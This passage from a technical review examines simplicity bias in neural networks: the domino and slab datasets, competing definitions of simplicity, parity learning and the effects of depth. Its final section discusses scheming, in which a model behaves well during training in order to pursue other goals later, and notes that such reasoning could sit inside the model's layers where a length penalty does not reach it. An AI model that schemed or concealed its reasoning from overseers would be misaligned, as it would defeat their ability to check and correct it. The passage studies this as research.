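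The early rise suggests that features learned from digits describe photographs better than random features do, which is consistent with the digits-only baseline of Kirichenko and colleagues. Between epochs 64 and 256, the probe's accuracy on the photographs then fell by about 8 percentage points. The fall was about 6 points, with a wider margin of error, when the initial weights were the usual size. When 5% of the training images had mismatched halves, the late fall disappeared.

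The probe's accuracy fell only when it was fitted with a light penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the probe's weights became about 50 times larger. The activations still contained the information about the photographs, but at a tiny scale compared with the digit, as the theory of Tsoy and Konstantinov predicts.

A probe can understate what a network contains, because it favours whatever varies most in the activations. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) traces this to the largest-margin classifier, which has a simplicity bias of its own. If the digit shifts the activations by 50 and the vehicle shifts them by 1, a boundary that uses the vehicle needs much larger weights to get the same margin as one that uses the digit. The paper proposes whitening the activations before fitting the probe, which means transforming them linearly so that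 they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. This requires no labels for the spurious feature and no knowledge that one exists. A network's last layer is the same kind of classifier as a probe, so it may neglect small-scale features for the same reason.

### When the digit only narrows the choice

In all the dominoes so far, the digit alone was enough to predict a single class, though not always correctly. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) built images in which the digit only narrowed the choice to two classes. The label was the class of the photograph. The digit 1 always appeared with an automobile or a cat, and the digit 2 with a dog or a truck. Du calls this imbalanced label coupling. The digit was an extra colour channel laid over the photograph, not a separate half of the image.

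A ResNet-18 trained on these images used both features in sequence. Du tested it on every combination of digit and photograph, including those absent from training. The network classified 99.7% of the images with the digit 1 as an automobile or a cat, whatever the photograph showed, and it chose between those two classes based on the photograph. It classified 99% of dogs with the digit 1 as cats, and most trucks with that digit as automobiles. It classified only 49.2% of all test images correctly, but it correctly distinguished vehicles from animals in 96.8% of them.

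The network had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs, because it needed them to resolve the uncertainty that the digit left. Du then reversed the roles, so that the label was one of four digits and the photograph only narrowed the choice to two. The network got 99.2% of the test images right, even though digits and photographs were now unrelated. It didn't need the photograph, because the digit already determined the label. Du compares extreme simplicity bias to a decision tree with one level, and what happens with coupled labels to a tree with several. A further dataset with white patches, digits and photographs produced three levels, in that order.

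Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, still well below the 87.8% of a network trained on the photographs alone. Almost all of the shortfall came from confusing automobiles with trucks and cats with dogs. The retrained network distinguished vehicles from animals 97.6% of the time, but when it got that right, it chose the correct vehicle or animal in only about 70% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, and the network trained on photographs reached 89%. In training, the digit had always separated automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, so the network needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals. This suggests that it learned the complex feature roughly to the extent that the simple one was not enough to classify the images.

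## What "simple" means: competing definitions

Researchers can test the claim that networks rely on the simplest feature only if they can identify that feature without checking which one a network uses. Otherwise the claim is circular, because any feature the network used would count as the simplest. Researchers can rank slabs by their number of thresholds. They have no measure as clear for digits and photographs, and the definitions of simplicity they have proposed measure quite different things.

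### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the number of linear pieces needed for the best possible accuracy. This definition works well on slab data, where it matched the features the networks used even when no coordinate was linear.

The pieces can't be counted in practice for images. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy on the photographs, since a trained network shows only what that network can achieve. Even for a fixed accuracy, a trained network gives only an upper bound on the number of pieces, because failing to find a smaller network doesn't prove that none exists. Shah and colleagues could therefore compare the two halves of a domino only at a single piece, which ranks them by simplicity but doesn't measure how much they differ.

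The count also doesn't depend on scale. A linear coordinate shrunk to a hundredth of its range still needs only one piece, although gradient descent would learn it far more slowly.

### Counting the directions a network uses

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias through the part of the input on which a trained network depends. Let P be a projection matrix, which keeps the component of an input x that lies along k chosen directions, and let P⊥ keep the rest. A network f with d inputs has the bias if three conditions hold for some P:

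- k is much smaller than d
- f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two examples x and x′
- a new network trained only on P⊥x reaches high accuracy

The middle condition extends the randomization test, in which Shah and colleagues randomized a feature they had planted. Here the researcher instead randomizes everything outside a few directions found after training. The last condition distinguishes bias from sensibly ignoring directions that don't help prediction.

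Morwani and colleagues prove that the bias arises in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Their data need one coordinate on which a single threshold separates the classes, with every example at least γ from zero. No other coordinate may be linearly separable, but at least one must separate the classes with a more complicated boundary. The coordinates must be independent of one another once the label is known. Suppose that training starts at a scale where the units turn substantially, and that gradient flow converges. Under some further technical conditions, the network then ends up computing

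f(x) = [max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)),

where x₁ is the linear coordinate. No other coordinate appears in the formula, however many there are. This function has the largest margin in the space of weights, so here training finds the optimum and still ignores the slabs.

The theorem covers a much broader class of data than the one Shah and colleagues proved, but it gives the linear coordinate a wider margin than the others. It requires γ to be at least 1, while every other coordinate has negative examples at 0 and positive ones at −1 and +1, which limits its margin to 0.5. In LMS-5 and LMS-7, all coordinates have the same margin. The theorem's result could therefore reflect a preference for either simple boundaries or wide gaps.

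Morwani and colleagues passed images through a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then trained a network with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 outputs. They used two subsets of ImageNet (Imagenette, which has ten classes, and a two-class version), Waterbirds and the dominoes. To choose P, they took the directions in which the first-layer weights were largest after training. The table gives accuracies in percent.

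| Dataset | Directions kept in P | Ordinary accuracy | All other directions redrawn | Directions in P redrawn | New network trained without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 | 71.9 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 89.9 |
| Dominoes | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 | 99.0 |

On the two-class Imagenette images, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for nearly all of the network's accuracy, yet a new network using the other 2,047 was almost as accurate. This is some of the best evidence that a similar bias occurs with natural images, though only in a small network on top of a frozen one. The approximation in the definition is fairly loose. Redrawing the other directions changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size, so these directions influenced the network's confidence. With larger initial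 weights, which barely move in training, the first layer did not concentrate on a few directions. Morwani and colleagues could still find a suitable P by optimizing it against the finished network, and two directions were enough for the dominoes.

These results don't show whether digits are simpler than photographs. The directions are in the outputs of ResNet-50, which already condense each image heavily, and a single direction there might reflect the digit, the vehicle or both. The number of directions also can't rank features by simplicity in general, because a linear coordinate and a 7-slab each occupy one. In the theorem, the network relies on the linear coordinate because of the assumptions about the boundaries and gaps.

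### Frequency and sensitivity

Another approach measures how rapidly a function's output varies as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues gave the name spectral bias to the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function first, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019). Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, turn frequency into a score. They evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs, split the resulting function into waves with a Fourier transform, and average the frequencies:

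C(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function with 80% of its strength at frequency 1 and 20% at frequency 3 scores 1.4, and one with the shares reversed scores 2.6.

Frequency and the number of pieces rank slabs in the same order. A classifier for a k-slab has to alternate over k intervals, which takes about k/2 periods of a wave, so a 7-slab needs a higher frequency than a 5-slab. For inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s, *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) uses degree instead. Every function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of its entries, and the degree of a product is the number of entries in it. For example, the majority vote of three entries is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. Parity, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and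 −1 otherwise, is the product of all the entries, so it has the highest possible degree.

The grid makes the Fourier score impractical for images. A small colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, so even ten grid points for each would require 10³⁰⁷² evaluations. Teney and colleagues mostly used networks with two inputs. For larger networks, researchers have instead measured sensitivity by gradually blending one image into another and adding up the changes in the logit.

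Chang and colleagues object that such a sum confuses complicated functions with steep ones. For example, the straight line 10x and the wave 0.5·sin(10πx), which turns ten times, both change by a total of 10 between x = 0 and x = 1. Their ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity avoids this by comparing two responses of the same network. To compute it, they split each image into three frequency bands, with the lowest covering the bottom quarter of the frequency range and the highest the top fifth. They then blend one band at a time with the same band of an image from another class, leaving the other bands unchanged.

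When Chang and colleagues made the activation function of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 smoother, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, so they consider the ratio more informative. They assume that smoothing strengthens the bias, but did not check this in another way. The ratio also depends heavily on training. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the sensitivities they report imply ratios of about 0.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.1 for ResNet-101 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, ResNet-50 had the higher ratio, at 1.59 compared with 0.57 for ResNet-101.

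A more basic difficulty is that the frequency of a pattern in an image is not the frequency of the function that detects it. Suppose one class has a fine checkerboard in a fixed position and the other has the same checkerboard with black and white swapped. The pattern has the highest frequency an image can contain, but a single weighted sum of pixels tells the classes apart perfectly, so the function is linear. Chang and colleagues connect the two frequencies through the intuition that using fine detail in natural images generally requires a rapidly varying function. That is plausible for textures that shift from image to image, but it doesn't hold for every fine pattern.

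Their own figures also suggest that image frequency is not the main reason photographs are the complex half of a domino. Before fine-tuning, the CLIP model based on ResNet-50 classified 70.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 62.0% when given only the lowest frequency band. Coarse information was therefore enough for most of the model's accuracy, although telling automobiles from trucks may take more detail than telling ships from frogs.

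### Short descriptions

A function can also count as simple if it has a short description. The strictest version of this definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers use the size of a compressed file instead. Teney and colleagues list a network's outputs over the grid and compress the list with Lempel-Ziv, which builds a dictionary of patterns as it reads. They measure complexity by the number of entries in that dictionary.

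Valle Pérez and colleagues based their claim that networks favour simple functions on a definition of this kind. They drew random weights for ReLU networks, turned each output into a yes or no, and recorded the resulting function. Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) yes-or-no functions of seven such inputs, yet one function accounted for more than 10% of their 10,000 samples.

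They then replaced the ReLU with the error function, an S-shaped curve, and the preference weakened as they increased the size of the random weights. At a weight variance of 4, no function appeared twice in 10,000 samples. For an error-function network with 32 layers and no added constants, they calculated that all odd functions are equally likely in the limit of infinite width, so the network has no preference for simple functions within that class. (A function is odd if reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the output.) The bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues found therefore depends on the activation function, the size of the weights and the depth.

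Yang and Salman proved a weak general rule for very wide fully connected networks. Random weights never give a particular product of higher degree more variance than one of lower degree, as long as both degrees are even or both are odd. However, the rule allows all of them to have the same variance, as in the 32-layer network. In the ReLU networks they analyzed, constant functions accounted for over 80% of the variance, so a typical random network gave nearly the same answer to every input. Constant functions are as simple as functions can be, but this result is little help in predicting which of two predictive features a trained network will use.

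Teney and colleagues extended these results to more architectures and found that the Fourier, polynomial and compression scores rose and fell together. Untrained ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and so did layer normalization at large weights. Multiplying activations together raised complexity, but the number of units per layer made no difference. Networks with other activation functions, such as sine waves, computed more complex functions as depth and weights increased.

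Two experiments connect these scores with training. In the first, each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three divisors but generalized only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three tasks after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies each activation function's input.

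In the second experiment, which resembles the dominoes, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted a number between 0 and 1. With a small multiplying constant, which gives simple functions before training, the networks relied on the colour. Their accuracy on the digit peaked at intermediate values of the constant and fell at larger ones. The digit is the more complex feature here, although it is the simple one in the dominoes, where it appears beside a photograph. The claim that "networks prefer the simplest feature" also needs a qualification, since networks built to favour more complicated functions used the more complex feature.

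Description length depends on the language of the description, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stressed. The remainder task illustrates this. Its rule takes one line in any programming language, whichever divisor it uses, but whether a ReLU network succeeded depended on whether the divisor was 10 or 4. Program length is therefore a poor predictor of what such a network learns easily.

### Paying for a model with data

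Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine description length with accuracy, using the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. The sender can first transmit a model p that predicts the labels, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total number of bits is

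L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the true label. This is a two-part code. The cost of the model is fixed, while the cost of the corrections grows in proportion to N.

Suppose, using invented description lengths, that a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, while a rule based on the digit takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If each rule's confidence matches its accuracy, encoding a label takes on average 0.811 bits with the colour rule and 0.081 bits with the digit rule, compared with 1 bit without a model.

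| Number of examples | No model | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 131 bits | 2,008 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 861 bits | 2,081 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 8,163 bits | 2,808 bits |

Up to about 265 examples, listing the labels gives the shortest description of the data, which corresponds to memorizing them. The colour rule then gives the shortest description up to about 2,670 examples, and the digit rule does beyond that. If networks behave like an ideal compressor, as Marty and colleagues propose, more data should move them from simple shortcuts to complex features that predict better.

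In the original slab and domino experiments, the simple feature predicts every label. Neither rule then needs corrections, so the simple rule gives the shorter description for any number of examples, and more data never leads to a switch to the complex rule. Adding further complex features doesn't change this, which is consistent with the result that networks ignored 249 slabs. The compression account thus reproduces extreme simplicity bias and predicts when it should end.

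Noisy LMS-7 is a harder case. The linear coordinate is uninformative for a tenth of the 40,000 training examples, so correcting its predictions takes about 4,000 bits. If each threshold takes ten bits to describe, a slab rule with six thresholds is only 50 bits longer than a rule with one. An ideal compressor would have switched to a slab rule long before 40,000 examples, but the networks kept relying on the linear coordinate.

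Marty and colleagues, however, do not measure the cost of a model by writing it down. They use prequential coding, in which a network is retrained on more and more data and at each stage predicts labels it has not yet seen. The model's cost is the total excess loss on the way to its final performance:

L(p) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th and p_N is the final one. A network that needs 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 examples and 0.1 bits from then on has a cost of 900 bits. In this sense, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. If a slab takes over 4,000 more examples to learn than the linear coordinate does, the networks' behaviour on noisy LMS-7 fits the theory after all.

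To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit always determined the label and its colour matched the label in 75% of the images. The networks relied on the colour when they had little training data and switched to the digit when they had more.

In another setting, the label followed the digit in only 85% of the images, and the meaning of the colours was reversed in half of them. A column of pixels at the edge carried one of 100 patterns, which showed which colour meaning applied. A network that memorized the patterns could therefore predict every label from the colours. The networks first learned the digit, but with enough data they stopped using it and relied on the patterns, which would be useless on images from a new source. More data made the networks less robust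 in this setting, although it had made them more robust in the other.

Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, then compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted networks would switch features with the size at which they did. The correlation was 0.976. This strongly supports the theory's quantitative prediction, especially since they had estimated each feature's complexity from separate networks trained on that feature alone. But the evidence comes from networks with two hidden layers trained on coloured digits, partly because the method requires training a new network at every dataset size. The theory also covers only models that use one type of feature, whereas the networks shifted gradually from one type to another.

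Researchers could apply prequential coding directly to dominoes, because it requires only a network and labelled examples of each half. It is the most practical description-length measure for comparing digits with photographs, although the result would depend on the network and the training method.

### Availability

All these definitions concern the complexity of a function. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network may also prefer a feature for its size or strength. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

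In their artificial data, each example has two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the sign of each predicts the label with a chosen accuracy. The network sees a list of 100 numbers,

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions. The factors a₁ and a₂ control availability by amplifying one feature relative to the other. Both features are equally simple in the sense of Shah and colleagues, since one threshold along a suitable direction suffices for either. A further control passes a feature through layers of a random network, which makes it harder to recover.

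Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z₁ and z₂ to see which feature its answers followed, and compared the network with the statistically best classifier. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was less predictive than the other. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

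A theorem for very wide ReLU networks whose weights barely change during training shows how much amplification compensates for a feature being less predictive. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of a class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so amplifying the weaker feature by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make the network more sensitive to it. If the weaker feature's accuracy is 75%, the factor is 1.9. The proof relies on several approximations, and the asymmetry appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

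In images, availability includes size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. It relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved recognition of birds shown against the wrong background. Models may therefore rely on the background because it is large, even though it is not clearly simpler than the bird.

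In these terms, the strong contrast of the digits in the dominoes counts as amplification. Hermann and colleagues did not test contrast under that name, but one could measure how much contrast contributes by dimming the digits step by step.

Availability can merely rename the preference it is meant to explain. For example, Hermann and colleagues concluded that the Waterbirds background was more available because networks relied on it more than its predictivity justified. The term does explain the preference when an experimenter changes a feature's size or amplification and the preference changes too, or when a measurement made before training, such as decodability in the untrained network, predicts which feature the network will rely on.

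### Four cases on which the definitions disagree

The table applies the definitions to a linear coordinate, a 7-slab, the fixed-position checkerboard described above, and the parity of 20 entries that are each +1 or −1. The parity results in the first two rows use the fact that parity depends only on the sum of the 20 entries. This sum has 21 possible values, and parity alternates from each value to the next, so 20 pieces along a single direction are enough.

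| Definition | Linear coordinate | 7-slab | Fixed fine checkerboard | Parity of 20 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | 1 | 6 | 1 | at most 20 |
| Input directions needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency of the function | low | medium | low | highest possible |
| Frequency in the image | does not apply | does not apply | highest possible | does not apply |
| Shortest program | short | short | short | short |
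| Examples needed to learn it | few | more | few if the contrast is high | very many |
| Availability | high | lower | depends on contrast and size | very low |

The checkerboard is among the simplest features by the number of pieces but the most complex by image frequency. Parity is nearly as easy to program as a linear rule, but it is the hardest of the four to learn from examples. Experiments with trained networks favour the definitions that rank parity as the most complex. Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks on sums of products of a given degree and found large errors at high degrees, regardless of the networks' depth. Neither the number of directions nor the length of a program would have predicted this, because both measures give parity and a linear coordinate nearly the same complexity.

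## Whether networks prefer shallow or cheap computation

Recognizing a digit probably takes less computation than recognizing a vehicle, so a preference for computation that takes fewer operations would give the same result on dominoes as a preference for simple boundaries. But the meaning of "cheap" is unclear here, because a fixed network performs the same operations on every input. A network with 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output does 5,000 multiplications in the first layer and 100 in the second, whether its answer depends on one coordinate or all fifty. The usual losses don't penalize operations either.

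### Three senses of "cheap"

Rules can differ in how much of the network they use and how long training takes to find them. A rule is *shallow* if a few layers can compute it while the rest only pass the result on. It is *small* if a few units can compute it. It is *quick to learn* if gradient descent reaches it in few steps.

The domino images, which pair a digit with a photograph, cannot show whether networks prefer rules that are shallower, smaller or quicker to learn, because all three preferences predict that networks will use the digit. A linear classifier is almost perfect on the digits and poor on the photographs, so the digit rule is shallower and smaller, and very likely quicker to learn. Shah and colleagues measured which half of the image determined the output, but not how many layers or units of a ResNet50 contributed to it.

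The slab data are more informative. A 5-slab and a 7-slab both need one hidden layer, but the 5-slab needs four units and the 7-slab needs six. A preference for shallow rules therefore cannot explain why networks with one hidden layer relied on the 5-slab in MS-(5,7). A tendency to use few units doesn't fit well either, because in the theorem of Shah and colleagues, every hidden unit ends up with a large weight on the linear coordinate, although the function is simple enough to need only two units.

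That leaves speed of learning. Shah and colleagues note that SGD quickly learns slabs with five or seven intervals, but that slabs belong to a family of periodic functions on which gradient methods are known to fail when the number of intervals is large. Learning therefore eventually slows as intervals are added, even though one hidden layer is always enough.

Prediction depth estimates how many layers a trained network needs to classify an example. It is the earliest layer from which a simple classifier can predict the class the network finally assigns. *Beyond Distribution Shift* uses prediction depth to look for spurious features, on the assumption that networks detect the easy ones in their early layers.

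### Parity, tables and exceptions

In a parity task, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. If the subset has eight bits out of sixteen, one hidden layer with eight units can compute the parity. The parity function is also short to describe, because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of sixteen, so 14 bits of information are enough to name the subset.

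The hard part of learning a parity is finding the relevant bits. On random inputs, knowing seven of the eight relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal from a partly correct subset. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarizes the theory. Kearns proved in 1998 that algorithms that learn only from averages over the data need exponentially many queries for the worst parities. Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that standard networks learn a parity of k bits out of n in roughly n^O(k) steps, with slow progress that doesn't show in the loss until accuracy suddenly jumps.

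A network with one hidden layer can memorize any table of labelled strings by giving each string its own unit, which turns on only if every bit matches. This is as shallow as parity, but a table of 8,000 strings may need up to 8,000 units, and its labels alone take 8,000 bits to write down.

The networks had a similar choice on noisy LMS-7, and they fitted exceptions to the linear rule instead of learning an exact slab rule. This is equally strong evidence against a preference for few units and against a preference for short descriptions. It doesn't test a preference for shallow computation, since both solutions need one hidden layer.

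Description length still fails to predict what a network will learn, even if the networks never reached the slab rule and a preference can only operate between rules that training can reach. That objection is fair, but only to the word "preference". The measure that Marty and colleagues used, the difficulty of learning a rule from examples, avoids this failure because it is close to the third sense of "cheap".

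### When the table beats the rule

Paren's own experiments compare short rules with memorization. Each feature is a string of d bits, half of which determine a parity. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn, and flipping a relevant bit in a chosen share of the examples makes it less predictive. Paren trained a three-layer fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which reads the string one bit at a time. Both trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples, stopping early if they fitted the training data.

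With 8,000 examples and no noise, both models learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits. The training data covered at most about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, yet both models classified new strings perfectly, so they had not just memorized the training examples. With 18 bits, the Transformer's behaviour depended on the amount of data and the length of training. The accuracies are averages over at least five runs.

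| Training examples | Steps | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the Transformer memorized the labels. An ideal compressor would have chosen the parity, because naming the right subset takes 16 bits and listing the labels takes 2,400. With 80,000 examples, the Transformer had neither learned the parity nor memorized the labels after 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity within 100,000. These results suggest that the network ends up with whichever solution it reaches first, and that the time needed to find a parity rises steeply with the length of the string, while the time needed to memorize rises with the number of examples.

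More varied data also slowed the Transformer's learning. When every batch contained fresh examples, it learned parities on 8 bits but was still at chance on 12 bits after 10,000 steps. The MLP improved with more data and learned parities on 22 bits with 80,000 examples. Paren suspects, but has not tested, that attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer combines information from different positions, has to pick out the relevant bits from a gradient that gets noisier as the data become more diverse.

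Two further experiments test more directly which feature a network uses. In one, an 8-bit parity predicted the label 85% of the time, and a second parity of 6 to 12 bits predicted it between 50% and 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, both models learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination, including when a 12-bit parity predicted the label perfectly. So networks don't always use a simpler feature over a more complex one that predicts better.

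In the other, the data had one perfect feature and five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both models struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more, although they fitted the training data almost completely. As on noisy LMS-7, they must have memorized the examples that the weak features got wrong. Oddly, the simplest weak features interfered least. When each weak feature had only two bits, one of them relevant, a linear rule could compute it, and the models learned the perfect feature at up to 12 bits.

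When Paren made a single parity less predictive, the Transformer handled the noise better and the MLP handled long strings better. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in Transformers, but the two networks differed in more than architecture. The Transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate. It also used weight decay and dropout, which tend to discourage memorization, while the MLP used neither. Paren therefore presents the study as a contrast between two setups. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a comparable trade-off. Networks with a stronger bias towards simplicity did much better on simple targets, but their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex.

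### A choice between two reachable rules

Paren builds on *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which measures simplicity by sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the average number of input bits that would change its output if flipped individually. It is 0 for a constant, 1.5 for the majority vote of three bits, and k for a parity of k bits, the maximum for a function of k bits. Earlier work had found that Transformers tend towards low-sensitivity functions.

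Peters and colleagues flipped input bits at random during training, kept the labels of the original strings, and tested on clean strings. For majority votes of five bits hidden among 20 or 40, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. But on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, the Transformers usually failed to recover the true function, even though they predicted the noisy data about as well as possible. Noise blurs fine distinctions, so the best predictor from noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function. Parity is an exception because no function predicts its noisy data better than parity itself.

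They then chose a true function with a much less sensitive rival that predicts the noisy data almost equally well. The Transformers converged on the rival, while the LSTMs memorized the training data. Adding a term to the loss that rewards high sensitivity let the Transformers learn the true function, though only within a narrow range of strengths for that term. (The abstract describes it as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, but the formula in the text penalizes low sensitivity.)

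This partly answers the objection about reachability. The Transformers could learn the true function from the noisy data, but without the extra term they still settled on the less sensitive one. However, the rival function is by construction at least as accurate on noisy data, so the loss may have favoured it slightly. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how much computation a function needs. Majority and parity differ greatly in sensitivity, though each needs at most one hidden layer.

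### What depth does

Deep networks can have trouble learning linear functions, which need no hidden layer. This is evidence against a preference for shallow computation. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions with many outputs. They varied the rank of these functions, which is the number of independent input directions that affect the outputs, from 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted every function perfectly. Deeper ones did worse, and the error grew with both depth and rank. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings and can't rule out that a better optimizer would succeed, but with ordinary training the extra layers did not simply pass the answer through unchanged.

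Their explanation is that depth favours low rank. They measure this on the activations of the second-to-last layer, using the effective rank

ρ = −Σ σᵢ·log σᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of a matrix that compares the activations for different inputs, scaled to add up to 1. Four equal singular values give log 4, about 1.39, and a single dominant one gives a value near 0. In random networks with 32 units per layer, the effective rank fell as Huh and colleagues increased the depth from 1 to 16 layers. It also fell with depth in networks that they had trained to zero error, and in linear networks the pattern appeared even with random search, which uses no gradients. They suspect that a larger share of all possible weight settings gives low-rank activations when the network is deep.

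Low rank can improve generalization. In one experiment, networks of depth 4 or 8 generalized better than shallower or deeper ones, and inserting extra linear layers, which do not expand what a network can express, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows theoretically that, when networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, great depth favours low-rank functions, and at the right depth the learned function has about the same rank as the true one.

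Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, show that depth has this effect without any penalty, and explain why using a simplified model of linear layers on top of freely adjustable features. Suppose each matrix in a product of L + 1 matrices has total size 1, spread evenly over r directions. Every singular value is then 1/√r, and the product has size r^(−L/2). With ten classes and L = 4, the most symmetrical arrangement of the classes uses nine directions and gives a product of size 1/81. Arranging the classes around a circle uses two directions and gives 1/4, about twenty times as much. A larger product gives larger logits and a lower loss for weights of the same total size, so depth favors arrangements with fewer directions. These arrangements separate the classes by smaller angles, which the researchers describe as trading discrimination for confidence.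 They also prove that great width pushes early training toward arrangements with more directions, which may be why ordinary networks often end up with the symmetrical one.

The theorem applies only when there are at least four classes. With two, as in the slab and domino experiments, the symmetrical arrangement already has rank 1, so this mechanism can't explain why those networks ignored the complex feature. Huh and colleagues also caution that their claim is only about the rank of a network's activations, not the simplicity of the function it computes.

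More depth doesn't always favour simplicity, either. Yang and Salman calculated how much of a very wide network's capacity to learn goes to products of each degree, with higher degrees standing for more complex features. Adding layers can raise a complex product's share up to an optimal depth, after which the share falls. In their experiments, deeper networks likewise learned more complex features, and too much depth hurt. Training all the layers rather than only the last one helped with complex features but was worse for simple ones.

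These results all compare networks of different depths. They don't establish how much of its depth a given network uses, so they don't show whether it prefers shallow rules.

### Extra reasoning and scheming

The difference between a rule that is short to describe and one that takes little computation matters in a debate about scheming, where a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) discusses arguments for and against expecting it. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, so a schemer's goal could be very simple, while the goal its developers intended may take a long description. A preference for short descriptions would then favour schemers. But a schemer has to reason more than a model that just wants to answer questions well, because it must also work out that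 good answers serve its goal for now and watch for when they no longer do. Carlsmith suggests that this extra reasoning might harm its performance in training, so that training would select against it, and that developers might be able to increase the pressure.

The second argument depends on whether the extra reasoning uses units that could have lowered the loss in another way. A Transformer of fixed size performs about the same number of operations per layer on each piece of text whatever its goals are, so reasoning on otherwise idle units carries no penalty. The amount of extra reasoning may also be small, because a model might conclude once that it should do whatever training rewards and then act on that conclusion without deriving it again. Extra reasoning does take more operations in models that write it out before they answer, and developers can penalize the length of that text. But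 such a model could still do some of the reasoning inside its layers, where the length penalty does not apply.

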